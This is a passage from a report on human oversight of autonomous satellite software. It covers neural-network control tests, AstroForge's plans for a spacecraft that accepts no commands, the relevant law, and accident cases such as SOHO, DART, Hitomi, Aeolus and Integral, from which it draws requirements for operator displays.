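The time an on-call operator takes to respond also shortens the review window. In the earlier example with one ten-minute pass per orbit, operators had 106 minutes to veto a burn due at minute 240. If the person on call needs 30 minutes to wake up, log in and find the right screen, 76 minutes remain. For a burn due at minute 150, the window was only ten minutes, so that person would always be too late. Before leaving its control room empty, a team should work out which decisions it will no longer be able to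 change.

Growing fleets are the main argument for automating decisions on satellites. In describing an experiment in autonomous early operations, ESA says that traditional operations will not be viable for the constellations it expects, with more than 40,000 satellites forecast for launch within ten years. The experiment covers the period just after launch, when a satellite has to find its orientation, unfold its moving parts, make contact with the ground and carry out its first manoeuvres. The target is a 50% increase in onboard autonomy, measured by the number of important functions the satellite can perform itself. This does not measure whether an operator could follow what the satellite is doing.

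The Starlink report is unusually detailed about manoeuvres and failed satellites but doesn't cover alarms or staffing. To judge an unattended control room, outsiders would need to know how many alarms went off, how many a person answered, how quickly, and what that person changed. Companies rarely publish this information, describe their screens or report cases in which a reviewer missed a bad decision.

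### Neural networks in control of a satellite

The best-documented test of a neural network controlling a satellite took place aboard InnoCube on 30 October 2025. Djebko and colleagues report that the network began turning the satellite at 10:43:24 UTC, during a pass, and brought it within one degree of its target 114 seconds later. The network then held that orientation for the remaining 276 seconds of the recorded manoeuvre.

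InnoCube couldn't yet run stored lists of commands, so operators conducted the test live. They could in principle have sent a command to stop it, but they might not have been quick enough. Under the test's limits, a faulty network could have taken two of the three wheels from rest to their maximum permitted speed in 20 seconds. The published telemetry has one reading every two seconds, so an operator would have had about ten readings to notice the problem and respond. The Safety Cage, which monitored the satellite on board, was the more practical protection.

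Later, the satellite could run tests of up to 15 minutes between ground-station passes, without live supervision. If the Safety Cage intervened, an operator had to reset the system before another test. Switching everything off was safe because InnoCube can collect enough solar power even while tumbling. A satellite that has to keep its panels pointed at the Sun would need a backup controller instead.

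The test was also designed so that operators could check the results by eye. The target of every manoeuvre was defined as the same four numbers, (1, 0, 0, 0), so operators could see at once from the raw values on the dashboard how far the satellite still had to turn. This takes little effort and is useful for any test of a new controller.

However, the dashboard and the network relied on the same gyroscopes to measure the satellite's orientation. If the gyroscopes drifted, the network would point the satellite in the wrong direction and the dashboard would still show success. The wheels also sometimes took up to 20 seconds to start, and at low speeds their readings could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute. An operator who didn't know this might have blamed the network.

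The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) says that a neural network controlled a small satellite's orientation within a single orbit, without human intervention, and avoided hazardous conditions. A watchdog and a run-time assurance system ran in "shadow mode", which means they calculated how they would have responded but did not control the satellite, so neither could have stopped the network. AFRL doesn't say who could have stopped it, what operators on the ground saw or whether another safety system was active.

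| Test | What could stop the network | What the ground saw |
|---|---|---|
| InnoCube, first test, 2025 | Safety Cage; in principle, an operator in live contact | Live telemetry on a dashboard |
| InnoCube, later unattended tests | Safety Cage and a 15-minute limit | Recorded telemetry |
| AFRL, 2026 | Not stated; watchdog and run-time assurance were in shadow mode | Not stated |

Other companies have reported running learned or autonomous software in orbit. In 2024, Advanced Space tested a neural network that plans manoeuvres on its CAPSTONE spacecraft. The first attempt ran into a software failure, which the company says unintentionally tested the error handling. In the second, the network designed a manoeuvre, which is much less risky than carrying one out, and a separate onboard check validated the design.

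SatNews' *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (2026) announced another demonstration in August, on a satellite in low orbit. Sedaro, a simulation company, had already tested autonomy software on a NOVI Space satellite, and says that the earlier software was "successfully uplinked and executed onboard". Software can be "validated" or "executed" on a satellite's computer while the usual controller still controls the satellite, in which case an operator has no decision to override. Announcements of such tests should state which commands the software could issue and who could block them.

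The type of command a learned system issues also affects how easily an operator can review it. Whitney and Melville (2025) describe a neural network that chooses high-level actions for a small satellite, such as pointing at the Sun, and leaves the detailed control to conventional software. An operator can judge whether pointing at the Sun was sensible much more easily than whether a wheel needed a particular torque, although the network's reason for the choice may remain unclear.

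### AstroForge's shadow trial and its one-way spacecraft

AstroForge, a company that wants to mine asteroids, plans to go further. Wall (2026), in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*, reports two separate plans, which the company announced on 22 September 2026:

- DeepSpace-2 would run the autonomy software in shadow mode. Gialich, in *We Built the Spacecraft*, gives the fourth quarter of 2026 as the planned launch date.
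- Autonomy-1, planned for 2027, would send telemetry to Earth but receive no commands after separating from its rocket.

On DeepSpace-2, people would remain in control while the autonomy software ran in shadow mode, calculating what it would have done. Operators could then compare its decisions with their own without risk to the spacecraft. Shadow mode had a different purpose in AFRL's test, where a network controlled the satellite and the safety systems were in shadow.

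Such a trial can expose obvious mistakes, but it can't fully show how the software would handle the results of its own decisions. If the software would turn the spacecraft left but operators turn it right, every later comparison starts from the operators' choice. Serious faults may also be too rare to appear. If the software made 300 independent decisions without a serious mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a mission with 100 critical decisions would have a 63% chance of at least one serious mistake. AstroForge would need many more decisions, or simulations that closely match the real mission, to justify much confidence in the software.

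On Autonomy-1, operators would lose all five forms of override and could not upload a software correction. The displays would be useful only for understanding the flight and improving the next spacecraft.

AstroForge says the mission will be the first to finish "without a single command from the ground". Sputnik 1 arguably did this in 1957, because it carried radio transmitters but no command receiver, though it had almost no decisions to make. AstroForge's mission would be new because its spacecraft would make complicated decisions that nobody could correct.

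DeepSpace-2's design offers some protection against hardware faults. AstroForge describes two redundant sets of electronics, each with a radiation-hardened microcontroller for basic functions and a more powerful computer for tasks such as tracking asteroids. The spacecraft should survive the loss of any single computer, sensor or wheel. Redundancy helps less with a software mistake, since two computers running the same program can make the same bad decision.

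### Whether to give up ground control

Supporters of more autonomy mainly cite the size of fleets and the speed of events. Halliwell (2026) argues in *AI is ready to run spacecraft* that as constellations grow, people will find them increasingly difficult to run. Cunio, quoted in Kratos' *Autonomy On Orbit*, says companies can't keep assigning dedicated operators to individual satellites when fleets become very large. Sedaro goes further and calls autonomy essential for commercial success and strategic advantage.

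The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* bases the argument on speed. It describes a hypothetical early-warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit that detects an approaching threat and has only seconds to escape. The article cites a "massive light-time delay", but this is an exaggeration, since a radio signal travels that far in about an eighth of a second. The argument doesn't depend on the signal delay, because people could easily take too long to understand the threat and agree on a response.

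These are good reasons to let satellites act without approval, but not to remove the command receiver, because a satellite can act within seconds and still accept a correction an hour later. Stronger reasons for removing it would be lower cost, less equipment to fail and protection against an attacker who sends false commands. A demonstration without a receiver also has some value because it forces engineers to solve every problem on board. Removing the receiver may be a reasonable gamble for a small spacecraft far from anyone else, since the company mostly risks its own mission.

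The case for keeping ground control is that designers can't foresee everything. People may have information the software lacks, as the MACHINA operators pointed out, or discover a software error after launch, and the command link lets them act on either. Being able to intervene matters more in crowded orbits, where one satellite's mistake can destroy another company's satellite and leave debris that endangers many more.

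Some critics accept automation but want rules for it. The Space Review calls for agreed guidelines on how spacecraft approach or avoid one another autonomously. Sgobba wants companies to tell regulators, before approval, how many avoidance manoeuvres their fleets will need and whether their satellites have enough fuel and automation to perform them. That would be useful, especially if companies also had to say what happens when the automation fails.

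### What the law requires

No law discussed here requires a person to review each automated manoeuvre. The Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for authorising and continually supervising private space activities, but it lets each government decide how to do so.

In the United States, companies generally need an FCC licence for a satellite's radio. AstroForge's chief executive called an experimental FCC licence for an earlier spacecraft "our last gate to fly", according to Payload's *AstroForge Picks Up First Commercial Deep Space License*. SpaceX's licences require reports on manoeuvres, outages and failed satellites, but do not require a human decision before each burn. The FCC's rules on space debris also ask licence applicants to certify that "the operator" will review collision warnings and reduce the risk if necessary. Here "the operator" means the company, so the wording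 does not exclude review by software.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override their output, and stop them safely. It doesn't require these people to approve every decision, and the oversight needed depends on the system's risks, autonomy and use.

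The Act's rules for high-risk AI probably don't apply to many satellites. Its list of high-risk uses doesn't name satellites, though it includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, which might cover some communications networks. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes or developed only for scientific research. A simple rule that people wrote, such as "move if the probability exceeds this limit", may not count as AI. Lawmakers have also postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses until December 2027.

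The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025, with rules intended to apply from 2030. It covers safety, resilience and environmental effects, and would require companies to use a collision-warning service. The proposal contains no general requirement for a human to approve avoidance manoeuvres.

AstroForge may face a more direct obstacle in the international Radio Regulations. Spacecraft must be able to stop transmitting immediately on remote command when the regulations require it, for example because of harmful interference. A spacecraft with no command receiver could not meet that requirement as written. AstroForge could fit a simple receiver that accepts only a command to stop transmitting, and leave every other decision to the software.

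## What accident and incident reports show about human intervention

When an agency loses a satellite, or nearly does, investigators sometimes reconstruct what the satellite did and what its operators knew, often to the minute. The five cases below date from 1998 to 2021, and none involved a modern learned model. Four involved automation that followed fixed rules, and the other mostly involved people at two organisations exchanging emails.

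| Case | What the automation did | What operators could see | How long they had | Which commands remained possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOHO, 1998 | Entered safe mode three times and fired thrusters that made the satellite spin | Two gyroscopes that disagreed, and stored telemetry that nobody opened | Over five hours | Nearly all, until contact ended |
| DART, 2005 | Steered into another satellite because of wrong navigation data | Navigation errors and high fuel use | About three hours after fuel use rose | None |
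| Hitomi, 2016 | Turned away from the Sun, then spun itself apart | Signs of trouble in three passes, but nobody was monitoring the telemetry | Nearly five hours, with 38 minutes of contact | Probably some, but the team had planned none |
| Aeolus, 2019 | Carried out a burn that people had planned | A collision probability that rose for days | About a week | All |
| Integral, 2021 | Entered a safe mode that relied on failing thrusters | Patchy telemetry | Three hours of battery at first, later more than six | Wheel speeds and power switches, but no reliable thrusters |

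### SOHO and the wrong gyroscope

SOHO, a joint NASA and ESA mission, observes the Sun from an orbit around a point between the Sun and Earth. In 1998 it had three gyroscopes to measure its roll, or rotation about the axis pointing at the Sun. Gyro A controlled the roll in safe mode, Gyro B triggered safe mode if the satellite rolled too fast, and Gyro C served the main computer.

On 24 June, operators ran a compressed maintenance schedule that contained two errors. One command sequence stopped Gyro A to reduce wear, but left out the command that would have let the satellite restart it in safe mode. Another left Gyro B on a setting that made the roll rate look 20 times higher than it was. The joint NASA/ESA (1998) investigation board reconstructed what followed (times in UTC):

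- 23:16: Gyro B's false reading triggers safe mode, although the satellite is behaving normally.
- 01:52: Operators have found and corrected Gyro B's setting, but haven't noticed that Gyro A is stopped.
- 02:16: They start the return to normal operation, which relies on Gyro A.
- 02:34: The thrusters begin to spin the satellite. Less than a minute later, Gyro B correctly triggers safe mode again.
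- 03:53: Operators switch Gyro B off because they think it is faulty.
- 04:35: During a second attempt at recovery, the thrusters spin the satellite again.
- 04:38: SOHO enters safe mode for the third time, but can't stabilise itself.
- 04:44: Operators lose contact.

The thrusters fired because of a correction for gyroscope drift. A running gyroscope shows a slight rotation even when the satellite is still, so the computer subtracted about 0.6 degrees an hour from the reading. Gyro A was stopped and read zero, so after the subtraction the computer calculated a slow roll that didn't exist. In 14 minutes this produced an apparent error of about 0.14 degrees, and the thrusters fired to remove it. Gyro A couldn't register the real spin they caused, so the apparent error remained.

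The operators misread the satellite's state, and their response made it worse. Gyro A showed no roll, which could mean either that the satellite was steady or that the gyroscope had stopped. Gyro B showed a changing roll. The operations manager and an engineer from the manufacturer concluded that Gyro B was wrong, probably in part because it had caused a false alarm a few hours earlier. Switching Gyro B off removed the automatic protection against a fast roll, and contact ended 51 minutes later.

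SOHO stored the last three frames of telemetry from before each safe mode, which would have shown that Gyro A wasn't spinning. The team's old control centre couldn't display these frames conveniently, a fault reported in 1994. A new control centre could, and the team was working there when the first safe mode began, but the operators moved back to the old one four minutes later without opening the frames.

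SOHO's designers intended safe mode to keep the satellite safe for at least 48 hours, but operators began the first recovery after about two hours and the second after 46 minutes. The NASA/ESA board blamed the early starts partly on a shortcut taken in March 1998, which had set off another safe mode but done no lasting harm. Still, a display counting down from 48 hours would have been misleading, because the safe mode depended on a gyroscope that wasn't running. Nobody knows how long SOHO would have stayed stable if operators had waited.

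The board concluded that checking whether Gyro A was spinning, at any time in those five hours, would have prevented the loss of control. Investigators knew in hindsight which reading mattered, but the operators' script had required them to confirm that Gyro A was spinning and to examine the stored frames before starting a recovery.

According to ESA's *SOHO Recertification Board recommendations* (1998), SOHO was pointing at the Sun again by December with all its instruments on, though it no longer had a backup roll gyroscope.

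### DART and the missing command receiver

Unlike SOHO's operators, who could have sent the right command, the team that watched NASA's DART spacecraft couldn't send any. NASA launched DART in April 2005 to approach an older satellite, MUBLCOM, and manoeuvre around it without help from the ground. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* explains that DART had no means of receiving commands, which its designers considered consistent with a demonstration of autonomy.

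DART's mission was supposed to last 24 hours. During the first eight, it reached MUBLCOM's neighbourhood as planned, although people on the ground noticed irregularities in its navigation. As it began its final approach, they saw that it was using far too much fuel and would probably have to stop early. Less than 11 hours after launch, DART hit MUBLCOM, though nobody knew this at the time. Just under four minutes after the collision, DART's software calculated that its fuel was nearly gone and began its planned departure.

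The main problem was a satellite-navigation receiver whose measurements of DART's velocity were off by about 0.6 metres per second. Whenever the software's estimate of position and velocity differed too much from the measurements, the software reset the estimate using the receiver's data, which reintroduced the error. This happened about every three minutes, and DART kept firing its thrusters in response to the wrong data.

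A short-range sensor could have measured the distance to MUBLCOM, but the software would only use those measurements once DART entered an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 metres. DART missed the sphere by less than two metres. The sensor kept supplying the direction to MUBLCOM, so DART steered towards it without an accurate distance. At impact, DART was approaching at 1.5 metres per second, while its software calculated that MUBLCOM was 130 metres away and that DART was moving away from it. The collision-avoidance system activated 83 seconds before impact, but it used the same navigation data and couldn't take effective action.

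DART's team therefore had none of the five forms of override, and no display could have given them one. A command receiver might have helped, because the navigation errors and fuel use were good reasons to abort the approach. But the calculated distance was wrong, so an operator who relied on it would not have expected a collision. The fuel reading was also wrong, and the software treated the fuel as nearly gone when about 30% remained. NASA withheld the full investigation report because of export controls, and the public overview doesn't describe the team's screens, so it isn't clear how strong the case for an abort would have looked.

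MUBLCOM appeared to suffer no significant damage and resumed operating after an automatic reset. AstroForge's planned Autonomy-1 would also fly without accepting commands, but much farther from other operators' satellites.

### Hitomi and three unwatched passes

Hitomi was an X-ray observatory that JAXA, the Japanese space agency, launched into low orbit in February 2016. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) gives this sequence for 26 March (Japanese time):

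- 03:02 to 03:13: During a pass over Uchinoura in Japan, all readings are normal. Hitomi is turning towards a new target.
- About 04:10: Out of contact, it begins to rotate slowly when it should be still.
- 05:49 to 06:02, 07:31 to 07:44 and 09:52 to 10:04: In three passes over stations in Spain and Australia, telemetry shows the wrong attitude and abnormal temperatures. Power is low in the first and third; Hitomi is in darkness during the second.
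- About 10:06 to 10:10: Hitomi switches to a safe mode that uses thrusters, which make it spin faster.
- About 10:37: Its solar panels and an extended boom break off.
- 16:40: Uchinoura receives no signal.

Most of the decisive events happened while Hitomi was out of contact with the ground, but the warning signs appeared during contact. The time of the switch to safe mode is uncertain, because JAXA elsewhere places it during the 09:52 pass. The later time seems more likely, because Hitomi would switch once its reaction wheels had stored 120 units of angular momentum, and telemetry from the 09:52 pass showed 112.

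Hitomi's rotation began with a false estimate of gyroscope drift, as on SOHO. The software normally corrected the gyroscopes with a star tracker, a camera that works out the satellite's orientation from the stars. After each large turn, the estimated drift rose briefly, then settled as star-tracker data arrived. This time the data stopped before the estimate had settled, and it stayed at 21.7 degrees an hour. The software calculated that Hitomi was rotating when it wasn't, and started it rotating by using the reaction wheels to correct the error.

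The star tracker was working again about four minutes later. By then the software's estimate of Hitomi's orientation would have been wrong by about 1.4 degrees. The software rejected any star-tracker measurement that differed from its estimate by more than one degree, so it kept rejecting the correct measurements. It didn't use Hitomi's Sun sensor to check for this kind of error because the sensor's accurate range was narrower than the range of angles needed for observations, and the project wanted to avoid unnecessary safe modes.

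JAXA's project team and Hitomi's designers had discussed an automatic check for missing star-tracker updates. They decided that people on the ground could watch a count in the telemetry instead, but they didn't communicate the procedure properly. Since 17 March, JAXA had also used the overseas stations only to measure the satellite's distance, without monitoring its telemetry, so nobody was making the check that the design depended on.

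At 21.7 degrees an hour, Hitomi would have turned about 36 degrees by the start of the first overseas pass, 73 by the second and 124 by the third, so anyone who looked would have seen growing evidence of the rotation. The first pass began almost five hours before the breakup.

It is harder to judge whether operators could have saved the satellite. At this stage of the mission, JAXA sent commands only from Uchinoura, and the satellite's next pass there came six hours after the breakup. But the radio link worked normally in all three overseas passes, and JAXA had run command operations around the clock in the first days of the mission, so it could probably have arranged an emergency command.

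Commanding safe mode, the obvious emergency response, could have destroyed Hitomi sooner. On 28 February, JAXA had uploaded new thruster settings in which a contractor's employee, preparing such settings for the first time, had entered negative numbers where the software needed positive ones. Nobody had tested the settings in a simulator. With them, the thrusters would accelerate a spin that they should have stopped. JAXA describes a safer response, an early switch to a different safe mode that used the wheels instead and reset the false drift estimate. To choose it, an operator would have needed to know that the thruster settings were untested.

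### Aeolus and the message SpaceX missed

In the Aeolus case, the danger came from outside the satellite and people made all the important decisions. Aeolus was an ESA satellite that measured winds. In late August 2019, US tracking data showed that it might pass dangerously close to a Starlink satellite at 11:02 UTC on 2 September. ESA (2019) describes the exchange:

- Wednesday 28 August: ESA contacts the Starlink team, which replies within a day that it has no plan to act.
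- Thursday evening: The probability of a collision passes 1 in 10,000, ESA's threshold for a manoeuvre.
- Sunday: The probability reaches about 1 in 1,000. ESA decides to move Aeolus and uploads the commands.
- Monday, 10:14 to 10:18 UTC: Three short burns begin to raise Aeolus's orbit by 350 metres.
- About 11:30: Aeolus makes contact as expected.

SpaceX said afterwards that it had missed a warning, but reports differ on the details of the cause. A news report reposted on a forum, *European satellite in near collision with SpaceX Starlink craft* (2019), quotes a spokesperson who blamed a bug in SpaceX's on-call system. According to Gizmodo (2019), the company said it never received the expected alert. Seradata's *ESA moves its Aeolus spacecraft in “game of chicken” to avoid SpaceX* (2019) mentions an internal email failure and calls SpaceX "apparently unresponsive", although SpaceX had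 replied to ESA's first message. The accounts are consistent if SpaceX replied while the risk was low and then missed the warning that it had risen.

If so, SpaceX lost more than three days in which it could have reconsidered. ESA lost very little, because it could still move its own satellite. SpaceX's first reply was useful even after it was out of date. ESA says the early contact let it plan a manoeuvre knowing that the other satellite would stay on its predicted path. A late decision by SpaceX to move its satellite might have been worse than silence, because both satellites could have moved into the same place.

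The close approach had a collision probability of 1 in 1,000, so the satellites would almost certainly have missed each other even if nobody had acted. ESA called for automated coordination to replace emails between operators, and Starlink satellites now make avoidance manoeuvres automatically.

### Why Integral's operators had a chance

Integral, an ESA gamma-ray observatory launched in 2002, came close to being lost. Around midday on 22 September 2021, a charged particle switched off one of its three active reaction wheels, and the satellite began to turn. Safe mode started, but it needed thrusters that had been unreliable since 2020, and they failed after working briefly. Ground controllers' first attempt to recover the satellite also failed.

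ESA's *Three hours to save Integral* (2021) reports that the satellite was rotating about once every 21 minutes and wobbling unpredictably. Its solar panels faced the Sun only briefly, and its data arrived in short bursts. Operators estimated that the battery would last three hours, then extended that to more than six by switching off instruments and other non-essential equipment one by one.

Chapman, Southworth and Martin (2023), in *INTEGRAL operations and mission rescue without thrusters*, explain how engineers then regained control. The team put the control computer into a mode that accepted wheel speeds directly from the ground, and isolated the thrusters so that they couldn't fire. The calculation used the conservation of angular momentum. Over a short period, the combined momentum of the satellite and its wheels stays nearly constant:

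Jω + Ah = constant

Here ω is the satellite's rotation rate and J describes how its mass resists turning. The wheels' momentum is h, and A describes the directions in which the wheels point. A change in the wheels' momentum, Δh, therefore changes the satellite's rotation by:

Δω = −J⁻¹AΔh

Speeding up a wheel in one direction turns the satellite the other way. Operators in Germany posted telemetry values in the chat of a video call, an engineer at Airbus replied with new wheel speeds calculated from them, and the operators sent these to the satellite. The engineer's formula worked only for small steps, because the spinning wheels disturbed the satellite's motion as soon as it began to turn. For the last stage, the team used its normal planning software to calculate a turn back towards the Sun and sent the wheel speeds by hand, one set every two minutes.

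Controllers sent the first wheel commands in late afternoon and needed another three hours to bring Integral fully under control. A few hours later the spacecraft began tumbling again, probably because Earth had blocked its star tracker's view. The second recovery took about two hours.

Integral's operators relied on skill, but circumstances also helped them. The satellite's high orbit gave it almost continuous contact with ground stations, so operators could send a command and watch its effect. Hitomi's controllers would have had 13 minutes at most before the next gap in contact. Integral's computer also had a mode for direct wheel control, though nobody had designed it for this purpose. Its gyroscopes, which would have been off most of the time under the original design, were on because engineers were preparing an unrelated software update.

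The team also knew in advance that safe mode might fail. *The New Life of ESA’s INTEGRAL Spacecraft Without Propulsion System* notes that engineers thought the pipes still held enough propellant for one more safe mode. They were wrong, but months earlier they had adjusted one of the wheel-control modes as a partial backup, and they used it to complete the rescue.

After the recovery succeeded, the engineers wrote a ground procedure to repeat it systematically, but contact didn't cover the whole orbit. Chapman and colleagues then developed a new safe mode that runs on the satellite and uses only the wheels. A solution that a person improvises can become the next automatic protection, which is a reason to keep some low-level commands available even if operators rarely use them.

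### Display requirements the incidents support

These cases support a short list of requirements. The messages in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

| What the display should show | Incident behind it | Possible message |
|---|---|---|
| The age of the data, and any telemetry that nobody has checked | Hitomi's last monitored readings were normal, but later ones were not | "Last checked at 03:13. One later pass unread" |
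| Whether a sensor is running, next to its reading | SOHO's Gyro A read zero because it was stopped | "Gyro A: 0.0 degrees/s, STOPPED" |
| Which protections are off, unreliable or untested | SOHO, Hitomi and Integral all had a safe mode that couldn't work properly | "Thruster safe mode: new settings not simulated" |
| Which measurements the software is rejecting | Hitomi's software ignored a correct star tracker | "Star tracker rejected for 95 minutes" |
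| Whether a safety check shares data with the system it checks | DART's collision avoidance used the same faulty navigation | "Collision check has no independent distance measurement" |
| Whether the other company has confirmed the latest warning | SpaceX missed the news that the risk to Aeolus had risen | "Last reply predates rise to 1 in 1,000" |

The interface should also use the list of protections to show operators what they would lose before they switch something off. On SOHO, a confirmation screen could have warned that without Gyro B, the satellite would have no automatic protection against a fast roll. Operators would then have seen the risk of switching off the gyro by mistake, though the warning couldn't have proved that its readings were correct.

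SOHO also shows why operators need to see the contents of a stored procedure. Someone had modified an existing command sequence to include the option of stopping Gyro A, but hadn't changed the sequence's name. A person who reviewed the day's plan as a list of names would have missed the change. A plain-language list of the effects on the spacecraft, such as "Gyro A will stop; automatic restart disabled", would have been easier to check.

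More information might not have been enough. SOHO's team had instructions to check Gyro A but didn't follow them. Ground software could have blocked the recovery until someone confirmed that Gyro A was spinning, with a bypass for emergencies. Nobody was looking at Hitomi's telemetry, so even a perfect display would have helped only if software had also checked each pass and called someone.

No one has tested whether these changes would have altered the outcomes. SOHO would be a good test case because the board's timeline is detailed enough to recreate in a simulator. Researchers could give operators the same conflicting gyroscope readings with and without the word "STOPPED" and count how many switch off Gyro B.

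### What never reaches an accident report

Five cases can show how an intervention goes wrong, but not how often. Agencies investigate lost satellites and publicise dramatic rescues. The public seldom hears when an operator corrects a bad command during routine work or when software cancels an image unnecessarily.

Selective reporting can make human intervention look far more harmful than it is. Suppose, hypothetically, that operators intervene 10,000 times and 100 of these interventions do harm. If one in ten harmful interventions leads to a public report, but only one in a thousand of the others does, there will be ten reports of harm and about ten of interventions that did no harm. A reader of these reports would conclude that half of all interventions do harm, when the true figure is 1%.

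Published reports can also be biased toward successful interventions. A company may prefer not to publish an embarrassing mistake, while an agency has good reason to describe a successful rescue. The account of Integral's rescue comes from ESA and from engineers who took part, so it is a good source for what they did but doesn't show how many similar rescues failed.

The official reports mention some of the faults that did not lead to accidents. SOHO's crisis began with its fifth safe mode, and Integral's with its ninth. JAXA found 19 other problems with Hitomi's star trackers in the five weeks before the accident, none of which had destroyed the satellite. An investigator who knew only about the problem involved in the accident would greatly overestimate the danger of a star tracker dropping out.

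Operators see all the harmless events and may never have seen a disaster, which can make a risky practice look safe. SOHO's team had recovered from a rushed restart three months before the accident, and JAXA kept making large turns with Hitomi while the star-tracker problems remained unsolved. Nineteen harmless events in a row are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because if each event independently had a 10% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of getting through all 19 safely would still be about 14%.
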